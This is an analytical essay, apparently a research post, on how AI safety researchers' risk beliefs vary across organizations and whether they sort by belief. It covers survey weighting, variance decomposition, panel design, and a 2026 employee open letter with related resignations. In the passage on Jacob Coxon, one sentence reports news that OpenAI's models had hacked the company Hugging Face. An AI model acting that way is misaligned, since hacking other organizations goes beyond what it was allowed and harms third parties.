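Some of these figures are quite inaccurate. A researcher at CHAI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10. He also pointed out that many people do safety work at organizations that don't use the label, and that McAleese's list lacked several Chinese groups. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said McAleese's count of 25 people for the center was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research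 twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Safety staff at the labs are the hardest to count. After the labs refused to give figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. She reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column Mint reprinted in March 2026. Anthropic had 119, three times McAleese's figure. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, people who protect users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, and Anthropic said it spreads safety work across all its main teams.

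Disagreement over how many safety researchers work at the labs can move an average by several points. A rough division of McAleese's technical list puts 90 people at the labs, about 130 in university groups, and about 400 elsewhere, mostly at nonprofits but also at startups and the UK institute. Weighting the 2021 sector averages by those numbers gives 48%. Replacing the 90 with Glass.ai's figure of 373 lowers the result to 39%.

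Neither figure describes the field today. The answers are five years old, and both calculations use nine people from MIRI and Open Philanthropy to represent 400 people at dozens of organizations, most of which did not exist in 2021. If Open Philanthropy's average of 35% were used for those 400 instead, McAleese's proportions would give 32% rather than 48%. Here the choice of who represents the nonprofits affects the average more than the number of people at the labs does.

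### Post-stratification and its limits

Post-stratification weights respondents after a survey so that each group's share of the answers matches its known share of the field. If a group has $N_j$ people and $n_j$ respondents, each respondent stands for $N_j/n_j$ people. Using the number of invitations as the group sizes, 17 at MIRI and about 100 elsewhere, each of MIRI's five respondents stands for 3.4 people and each of the other 22 stands for about 4.5. These weights produce the 35% mentioned earlier.

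Weighting each group by its share of the field corrects for different response rates, but it requires at least one answer from every group. Bensinger's list included DeepMind, but no respondent named it as their employer. If DeepMind's researchers were a fifth of the field, their average should get a weight of 20%, but the survey has no average for them. An analyst could combine DeepMind with OpenAI in a "labs" group, but this assumes that DeepMind's researchers would have averaged 21%, as OpenAI's respondents did.

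It is more honest to calculate the result for several possible DeepMind averages. With everyone else at 37%, a DeepMind average of 10% would make the field's average 32%, and a DeepMind average of 60% would make it 42%. The width of this range is the missing group's weight times the range of its possible averages, so a small missing group adds little uncertainty.

Post-stratification also can't correct for selective response within a group. Suppose an organization has 20 staff, ten who put the risk at 20% and ten who put it at 60%. If two of the less worried staff and six of the more worried staff respond, the respondents average 50%, although the staff as a whole average 40%. Post-stratification would correctly weight the organization as 20 people but would still use 50% as its average.

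The same thing could have happened at MIRI. Twelve of its 17 invited staff either didn't answer or didn't name their employer. If those twelve averaged 30%, MIRI's true average would be 45%, not 80%, and the post-stratified average for the field would fall from 35% to 30%. The published answers don't show whether they did, but six people who left their employer blank gave 60% or more, and some of them may have worked at MIRI.

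Counting every organization equally also makes the average depend heavily on individual respondents in very small groups. CHAI's two respondents, who answered 15% and 63%, each carry 10% of the total weight, compared with 2% for each person at FHI. If the one at 15% had not replied, CHAI's average would have been 63% and the field's average would have risen from 40% to 45%. Merging small groups reduces this dependence, but the people in a merged group should plausibly resemble each other, and those at MIRI and Open Philanthropy do not, even though both are nonprofits.

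### Reporting a range instead of one average

The samples are small, the respondents chose whether to answer, and the weights are open to argument, so a skeptic could object that no average of these samples means anything. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong, the survey team itself told readers to treat its results only as "signposts". One FHI researcher who gave Bensinger an estimate of 40% also wrote that he or she was too uncertain for anyone to take the number seriously.

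The objection holds for any single average, but an analyst can choose a set of defensible weightings before seeing the answers and report the lowest and highest averages they give. For the 2021 answers, the five weightings in the table that include MIRI give averages from 29% to 46%. AI Impacts used similar reasoning in its worst-case check for people who dropped out of its 2023 survey.

If every possible set of weights were defensible, the average for the 2021 data could be anywhere from 21% to 80%. A defensible set needs to answer a stated question and be based on a count or a decision. For example, a 70% weight for labs looks too high compared with Glass.ai's count of 373 people. If about 530 technical researchers work outside the labs, as on McAleese's list, the labs would need about 1,240 safety staff to make up 70% of the total. That is roughly a tenth of their employees, which is plausible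 only if one accepts Anthropic's argument that much of its safety work happens outside dedicated safety teams.

The range reflects only the choice of weights, so sampling error should be reported separately. The mean of 29% under the 70/20/10 weights has a standard error of about 4 points, and the mean of 46% under the 20/60/20 weights has a standard error of about 6. Adding 95% margins of error widens the range to roughly 20% to 60%, without accounting for people who didn't answer.

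Despite this wide range, no weighting puts the average across the 27 respondents' organizations below 10%, since even OpenAI's staff averaged 21%. Whether the average is above a third depends on the weighting, so anyone who claims that it is would have to defend their choice of weights. Publishing each group's average, number of respondents and headcount lets readers apply their own weights. A team that has promised confidentiality can still publish these figures for groups above a minimum size, such as five people, if it tells respondents before they answer that it will do so.

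## Telling sorting apart from departures, recruitment and persuasion

In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the MIRI staff who named their employer were far more worried than respondents from other organizations, but a single survey can't show how the gap arose. Worried researchers may have moved to MIRI from elsewhere in the field. MIRI may also have recruited worried newcomers, its less worried staff may have left the field, or colleagues may have persuaded one another. These processes change the field's average and variances in different ways, so repeated measurements can distinguish some of them.

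### What each process does to the average and the variances

In the table, organizations A and B each start with people at 10, 30, 50 and 70. Each row applies a different process to that starting point.

| What happens | Beliefs at A afterwards | Beliefs at B afterwards | Mean | Total | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
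| Sorting (the two trades) | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 40 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| The two most worried people leave the field | 10, 30, 50 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 267 | 0 | 267 |
| A recruits a newcomer at 10, B one at 70 | 10, 10, 30, 50, 70 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 70 | 40 | 580 | 36 | 544 |
| The organizations drift apart by 10 points each way | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | 600 | 100 | 500 |
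| Sorting, then full conformity | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 40 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Everyone rises by 10 points | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Persuasion appears in two forms. In the drift row, A's staff all become 10 points less worried and B's all become 10 points more worried, perhaps because the two offices discuss different arguments. In the conformity row, people first sort themselves and then adopt their organization's average.

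Because sorting leaves the total variance unchanged, sorting alone implies

$$\Delta\,\text{between} = -\,\Delta\,\text{within}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{total} = 0$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one survey to the next. The whole distribution of beliefs also has to stay the same, including the mean, the median and the number of people at each value. Drift fails this test because the between variance gains 100 while the within variance loses nothing. Conformity fails because the within variance loses 500 and the between variance gains only 400.

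A failed test rules out sorting as the only process, but some sorting may still have happened. If everyone became 10 points more worried after the two trades, the mean would rise from 40 to 50, but the trades would still have separated the organizations by the same amount.

Changing the question between surveys can also produce a false failure. If clearer wording cut the noise variance from 200 to 100, the within-organization variance and the total variance would both fall by 100 without anyone changing their mind.

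### Why two separate surveys cannot settle it

Passing the test doesn't prove sorting either. Suppose the people at 50 and 70 leave A for jobs outside the field, and A replaces them with newcomers at 10 and 30. At B, the people at 10 and 30 leave the field, and newcomers at 50 and 70 replace them. Every number now matches the sorting row of the table, although nobody has moved between A and B. The four departures and four hires leave the field's distribution unchanged. Anonymous surveys before and after would give the same answers as if the four people who left had switched organizations instead.

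Persuasion can also produce the same result as sorting. This would happen if A's person at 70 fell to 10 and its person at 50 fell to 30, while B's person at 10 rose to 70 and its person at 30 rose to 50. Such an exact exchange of opinions is unlikely, but a survey with sampling error can't distinguish an exact match from an approximate one.

An organization's closure can have the same effect. Suppose A and B are already sorted and a third organization, C, has people at 10, 30, 50 and 70. Across all three, the between variance is 267 and the within variance is 233. If C closes and its staff leave the field, the mean stays at 40 and the total variance at 500, but the between variance rises to 400 and the within variance falls to 100.

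In pay research, the growth and closure of firms have explained much of the change in sorting. In *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend*, Bagger, Elholm and colleagues (2026) studied why high-wage workers in Denmark increasingly worked at high-wage firms between 1980 and 2019. The correlation between the two rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The typical firm's contribution to it hardly changed over the firm's lifetime, but employment shifted towards firms where the match was already strong. About 60% of the rise came from existing firms growing or shrinking, and 40% from firms opening and closing. Workers mostly moved directly from one job to another, so a study that counted only moves would have missed the underlying changes among firms.

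Research on political geography is another reason not to assume that people move to be near those who agree with them. *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* (Brown, Cantoni and colleagues, 2025) tracked the addresses and party registrations of about 143 million American voters between 2008 and 2020, and found that Democrats and Republicans increasingly lived in different places. It split the change in each area's share of Democrats into five parts: people moving in or out, young voters replacing those who died, other adults joining or leaving the electoral rolls, voters switching between the two parties, and voters switching between a party and no party.

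In counties that became more Democratic, people moving explained 12% of the change, while young voters replacing older ones explained 47%. In counties that became more Republican, moves explained 14% and switches between the two parties explained 40%. Earlier studies couldn't separate these causes because they relied on totals for each area or on a single snapshot of voters. AI safety researchers change jobs for different reasons than voters change homes, so these percentages don't apply to them, but a study of researchers would also need to follow individuals over time.

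### What a panel has to record

A panel survey, repeated with the same people, can show whether a person moved, left or changed their mind. Every round needs to include the same risk question and record each person's employer and the dates of any job change. Each organization also needs a stable identity in the data. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, and an analyst who treated the two names as separate organizations would count one closure, one opening and a move by every employee. Bagger and colleagues had a similar problem with Danish registration numbers, so they counted a firm with a new number as a new firm only when its workforce had also changed substantially.

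The panel should keep surveying people who leave the field. Otherwise a departure looks the same as a refusal to answer, and the people who leave may be those who disagreed most with their colleagues. Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, cite research in which investment professionals and physicians were more likely to leave workplaces that didn't fit their politics. Collecting personal email addresses helps, because a work address stops working when the person leaves.

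Each round also needs a sample of people who have entered the field since the previous round. Newcomers usually first answer after several months among new colleagues, who may already have begun to persuade them. Surveying participants in training programs such as MATS before they take their first job in the field would measure many newcomers' beliefs earlier.

For people who change employers, the analysis needs at least one answer from before the move and one from after. The last answer before a move may already reflect the new employer's influence, because someone who has accepted an offer may have been reading that employer's papers for weeks. Two earlier answers would show whether the person's belief was already changing. Song and colleagues made a similar check on pay by following workers from two years before a job change to two years after. They found no systematic rise or fall in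 earnings leading up to the change.

Researchers may end up with like-minded colleagues because they prefer them or because employers prefer like-minded applicants. Chinoy and Koenen cite evidence that business owners in Brazil are more likely to employ people who support their own party. A given match has the same effect on the between-organization and within-organization variances whichever side chose it, but asking panel members where they applied and which offers they declined would help to separate the two explanations.

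### Splitting the change among movers, joiners, leavers and changed minds

Suppose a panel follows the two identical organizations for a year and records these events:

- B's person at 30 leaves the field.
- A's person at 70 and B's person at 10 trade places.
- B recruits a newcomer at 50.
- A's person at 50 changes their mind and now believes 30.

An analyst can apply the events one at a time and recalculate the between variance after each.

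| Step | Beliefs at A | Beliefs at B | Between variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 0 | |
| Leaver | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 10, 50, 70 | 3 | +3 |
| Movers | 10, 10, 30, 50 | 50, 70, 70 | 360 | +357 |
| Joiner | 10, 10, 30, 50 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 306 | −54 |
| Changed mind | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 400 | +94 |

The field ends up exactly as it would after the two trades, so the year's surveys would pass the test for pure sorting. The panel shows that only one trade took place, and that the rest of the change came from a departure, a recruit and a change of mind.

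The order of the steps affects the result. In the reverse order, the changed mind adds 6 points, the joiner 6, the movers 273 and the leaver 115. The leaver contributes more because losing B's least worried member widens a gap that the movers have already opened. No order is the correct one, so analysts usually average over all of them. Across the 24 possible orders, the movers contribute an average of 307 of the 400 points, the leaver 64, the changed mind 50 and the joiner −21. The movers' contribution ranges from 207 to 443 depending on the order, and a report should give this range with the average.

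The same procedure works on real data, with each step applied to a whole group of people. The analyst removes all leavers, reassigns all movers while keeping their old beliefs, adds all joiners and then updates the beliefs of everyone who stayed in the field. Updating movers' beliefs separately from those of people who stayed with one employer shows how much of the persuasion followed a move. If an organization opened or closed, the analyst should handle the people involved in a separate step.

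The movers' contribution also needs to be compared with what random moves would produce. In the starting field, a trade between one random person at A and one random person at B raises the between variance from 0 to 63 on average, while the trade between the person at 70 and the person at 10 raises it to 225. Once the organizations are fully sorted, a single random trade partly mixes them again and lowers the between variance from 400 to 113 on average. Sorting may therefore be occurring even when the between variance stays constant, because it can offset the mixing from ordinary job changes. To estimate the effect of chance, the analyst can repeatedly pick people at random to make the moves, keeping the number of moves between each pair of organizations fixed.

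### How economists separate employers from employees

Pay research faces the same question in another form. When a firm pays well, either it pays more for the same worker or it employs workers who would earn more anywhere. Song and colleagues separated the two with a model that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis had introduced in 1999. Leaving out age and similar factors, the model is

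$$y_{it} = \theta_i + \psi_{j(i,t)} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of person $i$'s earnings in year $t$, $\theta_i$ is a part that the person carries from job to job, $\psi_j$ is a part that firm $j$ adds for all its workers, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. Only people who change firms reveal $\psi$. If workers who move from one firm to another typically gain 10%, and those who move the other way lose about as much, the model attributes that 10% to the firms.

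With $\bar\theta_j$ for the average personal part among firm $j$'s workers, the variance between firms splits into three pieces:

$$\text{between} = \mathrm{Var}(\psi_j) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\theta_j) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar\theta_j, \psi_j)$$

For risk beliefs, $\theta$ would be what a person believes regardless of employer, and $\psi$ would be the employer's influence. Suppose A averages 20 and B averages 60, and people become 10 points more worried when they move from A to B and 10 points less worried when they move from B to A. Influence then explains 10 points of the 40-point gap, and who works at each organization explains the other 30. Each organization is 20 points from the field's average, with 5 points due to influence and 15 due to who works there. The between variance of 400 is therefore the sum of 5² = 25 from influence, 15² = 225 from who works there, and 2 × 5 × 15 = 150 from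 the two acting in the same direction.

Song and colleagues estimated the model separately for five seven-year periods between 1980 and 2013 and compared the first with the last. In the 2016 draft, 36% of the rise in earnings variance came from a growing spread in firms' average worker, and 31% came from better-paid workers increasingly joining better-paying firms. The draft and their later version differ mainly in whether they call this second part segregation or sorting. Little of the rise in either version came from firms becoming more unequal in what they pay the same worker.

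The model adds the same amount to everyone at a firm. This suits an employer that makes all its staff more worried, but not a workplace where people converge on the average, because that raises some beliefs and lowers others. An analysis of beliefs should therefore also check whether the spread among long-serving colleagues shrinks over time.

### The bias that arises when few people move

When only a few people move, the estimates of $\psi$ are noisy, and the noise adds to their variance. Suppose employers have no influence, but each answer contains noise with a variance of 200. The difference between a mover's answers before and after the move then has a noise variance of 400. Averaged over four movers, the variance is 100, so the estimated influence of B relative to A is typically off by 10 points. With A at 20 and B at 60, the three-way split would on average attribute 25 to influence,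 although the true figure is 0. The errors also enter the personal part with the opposite sign, so the third piece, twice the covariance, is −50 on average instead of 0. This would wrongly suggest that people tend to join employers whose influence runs against their own views.

Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, measured this bias by deleting data. In Swedish firms with at least 15 movers each (45 on average), they found that firm effects accounted for about 6% of the variance in earnings. When they randomly deleted four-fifths of the movers, the estimate for the same firms rose to 13%. The estimated contribution of high-wage workers joining high-wage firms fell from about 3% to a strongly negative value.

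Each correction requires assumptions. One method estimates the noise and subtracts its expected contribution. *Leave-out estimation* does this by predicting each observation from a model fitted without it. The result depends on how much data is left out at a time. In one sample in *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018), the estimated variance of firm effects is 0.0296 when the method leaves out one year of a worker's data and 0.0241 when it leaves out the worker's whole history, probably because a worker's errors in different years are related. A panel of researchers would have the same problem, so the estimate should leave out each researcher's whole history.

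Another method, which *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) recommends, pulls all estimated effects towards the overall average. It avoids the few-movers bias and can use organizations that only one person connects to the rest. But it also shrinks real effects, which introduces a different bias. In a small panel, this could make employers look less influential than they are.

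Bonhomme and colleagues found that several corrections gave broadly similar results in five countries. They also note that the 2019 article by Song and colleagues made no such correction. The omission affects the article's estimates for any one period more than its estimates of change over time, provided that the number of movers per firm stayed about the same. Song and colleagues tried periods of up to ten years, which include more moves, and their results barely changed.

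AI safety organizations are far too small for a separate estimate of each employer's influence. It is more realistic to estimate one number, $\lambda$, for the whole field:

$$\text{change in a mover's belief} = \lambda \times (\text{new colleagues' average} - \text{old colleagues' average})$$

The analyst should use colleagues' average beliefs from before the move and, before estimating $\lambda$, subtract the average change among people who didn't move from each mover's change. A $\lambda$ of 0 means that movers keep their beliefs, as sorting requires, and a $\lambda$ of 1 means that their beliefs shift by the full difference between their new and old colleagues' averages.

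Chinoy and Koenen separated selection from influence by merging LinkedIn profiles with voter records and comparing people who made similar job moves at different times. Suppose one person moves from workplace A to workplace B in 2015 and another makes the same move in 2017. By 2016, B can have influenced only the first person. Any resemblance between the second person's politics and B's at that point is due to selection, and the first person's additional resemblance is due to influence. Among about 1.1 million people who changed jobs once, roughly 80% of the relationship between a worker's party and the workplace's politics came from selection and 20% from influence.

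Suppose a 2028 survey finds that researchers about to leave A for an institute whose staff are more worried average 50, those who made the same move a year earlier average 54, and A's staff as a whole average 40. Selection then explains 10 of the 14 points and influence 4. The comparison assumes that early and late movers would otherwise hold the same beliefs, which would be false if news pushed worried people to move sooner. Influence may be stronger for risk beliefs than for politics, since people rarely change their party registration but can quickly revise a probability. Chinoy and Koenen found almost no influence on people who already belonged to a party, but some on those who didn't.

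They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on observing job moves. Respondents chose between pairs of job profiles that differed in salary, coworkers' politics and other features. On average, Democrats would give up 3.3% of their salary for a company with a Democratic share one standard deviation higher, and Republicans would give up 4.0% for the opposite. AI safety researchers could likewise choose between job profiles that differ in pay and in colleagues' average risk belief. Their answers would show whether they want like-minded colleagues, but not whether they have acted on that preference.

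### How many organizations and people

A survey of 15 people at each of 12 organizations would have 180 respondents. If the true between-organization share is 0.10, the formula used for Bensinger's data gives a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.22, so even this survey might not show that organizations differ at all.

| Design | People | Standard error at a true share of 0.10 |
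|---|---|---|
| 36 organizations of 5 | 180 | 0.067 |
| 18 organizations of 10 | 180 | 0.062 |
| 12 organizations of 15 | 180 | 0.063 |
| 12 organizations of 30 | 360 | 0.051 |
| 24 organizations of 15 | 360 | 0.044 |

At a share this low, how a researcher divides 180 people among organizations hardly matters. Doubling the number of organizations helps more than doubling the number of people in each, but the field may not have 24 organizations large enough. At a 50% response rate, getting 15 answers requires 30 safety staff, and only six of the ten organizations in McAleese's table above had that many.

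Changes are harder to measure than levels. If two separate surveys each reached 12 of 15 organizations, and the share rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.11, which is larger than the difference. The share would have to reach about 0.35 for the surveys to detect a rise reliably. A panel can detect smaller changes because most of its members are the same people at the same organizations in both rounds, so much of the chance variation cancels.

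The number of moves is the main limit on how precisely the panel can estimate $\lambda$. If a tenth of the 180 people move to another participating organization each year, the panel records 36 moves in two years. With a total variance of 500 and a share of 0.10, two randomly chosen organizations typically differ by about 10 points. Noise of 20 points in each mover's before-and-after difference then gives $\lambda$ a standard error of 20/(10 × √36), or 0.33, which is too large to distinguish pure sorting from moderate influence. Two answers before each move and two after it would lower the standard error to 0.24. With only one answer before and one after, a standard error of 0.10 would require 400 moves.

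A panel of this size should therefore run for at least five years and invite every eligible person instead of a sample. Keeping members matters as much as recruiting them. If 20% of the remaining members drop out for good at each follow-up, only 51% are left after three.

### Protecting people in small organizations

A panel can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to link each person's answers over time. A third party, such as a university survey center that receives no money from the participating organizations, could hold the list of names and give the analysts answers labeled only with code numbers. Employers would provide staff lists but never see who answered. The third party would delete the list of names when the panel ended.

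Removing names isn't enough to keep respondents anonymous. If only one person moved from METR to Google DeepMind in a given spring, anyone who knows about the move could identify that person's row in the data. The survey center should therefore keep the individual records on its own computers, run other researchers' code there and release only the combined results.

Publishing an organization's average reveals more about individuals' answers in a panel than in a single survey. Suppose a team of five averages 30 in one round, one person leaves, and the other four average 25 in the next. If those four haven't changed their answers, anyone can calculate that the person who left answered 5 × 30 − 4 × 25 = 50. A minimum group size of five would prevent this, because the survey center couldn't publish the average of the remaining four. But it wouldn't protect someone who leaves a team of six, and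 raising the minimum to ten wouldn't protect someone who leaves a team of eleven.

The panel can avoid the problem by publishing organizations' averages for one round only, with respondents' consent, and only field-wide results after that. These results include the distribution of beliefs in broad bands, the variances between and within organizations, and the contributions of movers, joiners, leavers and people who changed their minds. The calculations can include small teams whose own averages are never published. Yearly results that combine several moves are safer than a new set after every round. The panel has to explain these rules in the invitation.

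### Results that would count for and against sorting

The researchers should publish their predictions before the first round, along with the exact question, the scale, the definition of an organization and the rule for who belongs to the field. Otherwise they could choose whichever comparison favors their explanation. If the between-organization variance rises, the explanations predict different results.

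| Explanation | Whole distribution of beliefs | Movers' beliefs before the move | Later changes in belief | Joiners and leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Unchanged | Already closer to the new colleagues' | No convergence on colleagues | Little effect on the gap |
| Departures | Usually changes | No closer than chance | No convergence on colleagues | Leavers disagreed with their colleagues |
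| Recruitment | Usually changes | No closer than chance | No convergence on colleagues | Joiners agree with their new colleagues |
| Persuasion | Usually changes | No closer than chance | Movers or stayers converge on colleagues, or organizations drift apart | Little effect on the gap |

Several processes will probably operate at once, so the predictions need numerical thresholds. Sorting could count as the main cause if movers, assigned the beliefs they held before moving, contribute more than half of the rise in between-organization variance, and if their contribution is larger than in 95% of the random reassignments. If joiners and leavers contribute more than half, turnover is the main cause. The same rule applies to persuasion, and a $\lambda$ clearly above 0 would be further evidence for it.

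Neither a rise in the between-organization share nor a few well-known people moving to employers who agree with them would by itself count as evidence for sorting. Sorting may also be offsetting the mixing from other job changes, so an unchanged share wouldn't be evidence against it. The plan should also set a minimum number of moves, such as 30, for reporting any conclusion about sorting from the panel.

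## What existing evidence says about sorting

Evidence of sorting among AI safety researchers would have to show that organizations differ in their average risk belief, that people move to organizations where colleagues already share their views, and that the field's overall distribution of beliefs stays the same as they move. No published dataset seems to cover all three. Most of the available evidence concerns differences between organizations, and much of it measures something other than risk beliefs.

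### Who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. That evening, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each of three companies by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for that company. The first three columns below give his figures, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

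To split the variance, we score each signatory as 100 and everyone else as 0, so a company's average is the percentage who signed. The last two columns show how much each company adds to the variance between and within companies, in squared percentage points.

| Company | Signed | Rate | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% | 6.7 | 188 |
| OpenAI | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% | 0.3 | 129 |
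| Google DeepMind | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 74 |
| All three | 1,095 of 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.9 | 391 |

Differences between companies account for 8.9 out of about 400 of the variance, or 2.2%, although Anthropic's signing rate is five times Google DeepMind's. The share is small because most people at every company didn't sign. Someone who guessed "didn't sign" for all 26,259 employees would be right 96% of the time, and learning where each person worked wouldn't change any guess. If ten times as many people had signed at each company, Anthropic's rate would still be five times Google DeepMind's, but the between-company share would be 37%.

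A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose that support for the letter follows a bell curve with the same spread at each company, and that everyone above a certain level of support signs. Given the three signing rates, average support would be 1.29, 1.83 and 2.07 standard deviations below that level, and about 8% of the variance in support would lie between companies. This figure is better for comparison with the between-company share of variance in risk beliefs, which are also a matter of degree, but it depends on the assumed bell curves.

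The staff numbers are doubtful. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and people may list a company they only do contract work for. Trask's total for three companies is more than twice Glass.ai's count of about 11,000 employees at four companies, which Mint reprinted in March. The companies have grown since then, but probably not by that much. If each company had half as many staff, the signing rates would double and the between-company share would rise to about 5%.

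Another problem with Google DeepMind's 1.9% rate is that Trask apparently divided signatories from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone, so the true rate is probably lower. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives "Google" as the employer for nearly all of these signatories, including one who works on security at Google Cloud.

Most signatories can't have been safety researchers. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at these three companies and xAI combined, so even if all of them had signed, they would be only about a third of the 1,095 signatories. The list also includes recruiters, account executives and infrastructure engineers. Many signatories gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", so nobody can calculate a reliable signing rate for safety researchers from the list. Safety researchers' signing rates could differ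 between companies much more than other staff's rates do, or hardly at all.

The way the organizers gathered signatures may also have affected the rates. thezvi thinks the effort concentrated on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If the organizers had more friends at Anthropic, its rate would be higher even with the same opinions everywhere. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which would have reassured employees who worried about their careers. OpenAI endorsed the letter too, and its chief scientist signed. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy withheld their names.

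Signing isn't a risk estimate either. The letter calls for the ability to slow down later, and a person who puts the risk at 2% could easily want that option. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they don't want a pause. Comments by two OpenAI employees show how much the signatories disagree. Leo Gao wrote that humanity is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while Vie McCoy opposes stopping and expects "a thousand beautiful futures". The calculation counts both as 100. Some very worried people may also have refused to sign because they found the letter too mild. Nate Soares at MIRI made that complaint, calling the letter "softpedaling".

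The letter is therefore weak evidence of a gap in attitudes between companies, and it suggests that any gap is small compared with the differences among colleagues. It records employers on only one date, so it can't show movement between employers or a stable distribution. The increase to more than 1,300 signatories by September doesn't show either one.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

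One of the Anthropic signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. According to the Polish news report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* (RMF24), he had left OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously.

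In his resignation posts, quoted in TechSpot (2026), Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are in a race to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. This is direct testimony about a gap between the companies from someone who knew both, but it is one person's impression, and he had chosen Anthropic because he already thought it was different. He also knew the companies at different times: he was at OpenAI until about spring 2026 and at Anthropic in July, when news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That news may have made people at both companies more worried.

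Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic looks like sorting. His resignation would have narrowed the gap instead, because he was worried and left the company he described as more worried. In the eight-person field after both trades, B's beliefs are 50, 50, 70 and 70. If someone at 70 leaves the field, the between-organization variance falls from 400 to 329 and the field's average falls from 40 to about 36. A departure like Coxon's can therefore make organizations look more alike. Unlike sorting, it also changes the overall distribution.

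Neither move would count in a study limited to safety researchers, since Coxon worked on making models more capable. Sources also disagree about the date of his first move. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while TechSpot dates the move to July, two months before he resigned. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of his risk belief from before he joined. He may have become more worried at Anthropic, in which case persuasion would explain part of what looks like sorting.

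Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

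Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also thinks AI could cause human extinction within a few years. He wrote that he stays because he hopes his work will make that less likely. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a worried person should work at an AI company. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of risk beliefs. An analyst who assumed that those who leave are worried and those who stay are not would misclassify Hubinger and Marks.

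The replies don't show what Anthropic's staff believe on average. An employee who put the risk at 1% had little reason to join the discussion, and might have hesitated to contradict senior colleagues in public. Coxon claimed that pressure can also lead people to understate their fear in public. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private.

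Marks also wrote that senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned than junior ones. If so, one company could appear more worried than another only because more of its senior staff answered a survey. The many well-known names on the July letter are consistent with his claim, but also with thezvi's suggestion that the organizers concentrated on senior people. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording seniority in a survey and comparing people at the same level.

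Some moves bring together people who disagree about risk. In the week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment. If Coxon was right about OpenAI, Christiano joined an organization whose staff were on average less worried than he was. He took a board seat rather than a job, but researchers could also take jobs because they disagree with an organization and hope to change it. Such moves would reduce the gap that sorting creates between organizations.

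### Looking for a record of departures

Coxon's case shows that at least one person chose an AI company partly for its attitude to safety. Finding out how common such moves are, and whether they outnumber moves in the opposite direction, would require a list of everyone who left, their next employers, and their beliefs before they moved.

There seems to be no such list for AI safety researchers. *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, from the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, is one of the longest press lists and covers twelve people who left one of the two companies and criticized it or warned publicly about AI. Ten left OpenAI, and two left Anthropic: Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team. Eight of the twelve left in 2024.

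Eleven of the twelve, including Coxon, had left OpenAI at some point. Five of them later worked at Anthropic: Coxon and, according to akrolsmir's copy of the July letter, Benjamin Mann, William Saunders, Jan Leike and Todor Markov. None of the twelve went from Anthropic to OpenAI. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time.

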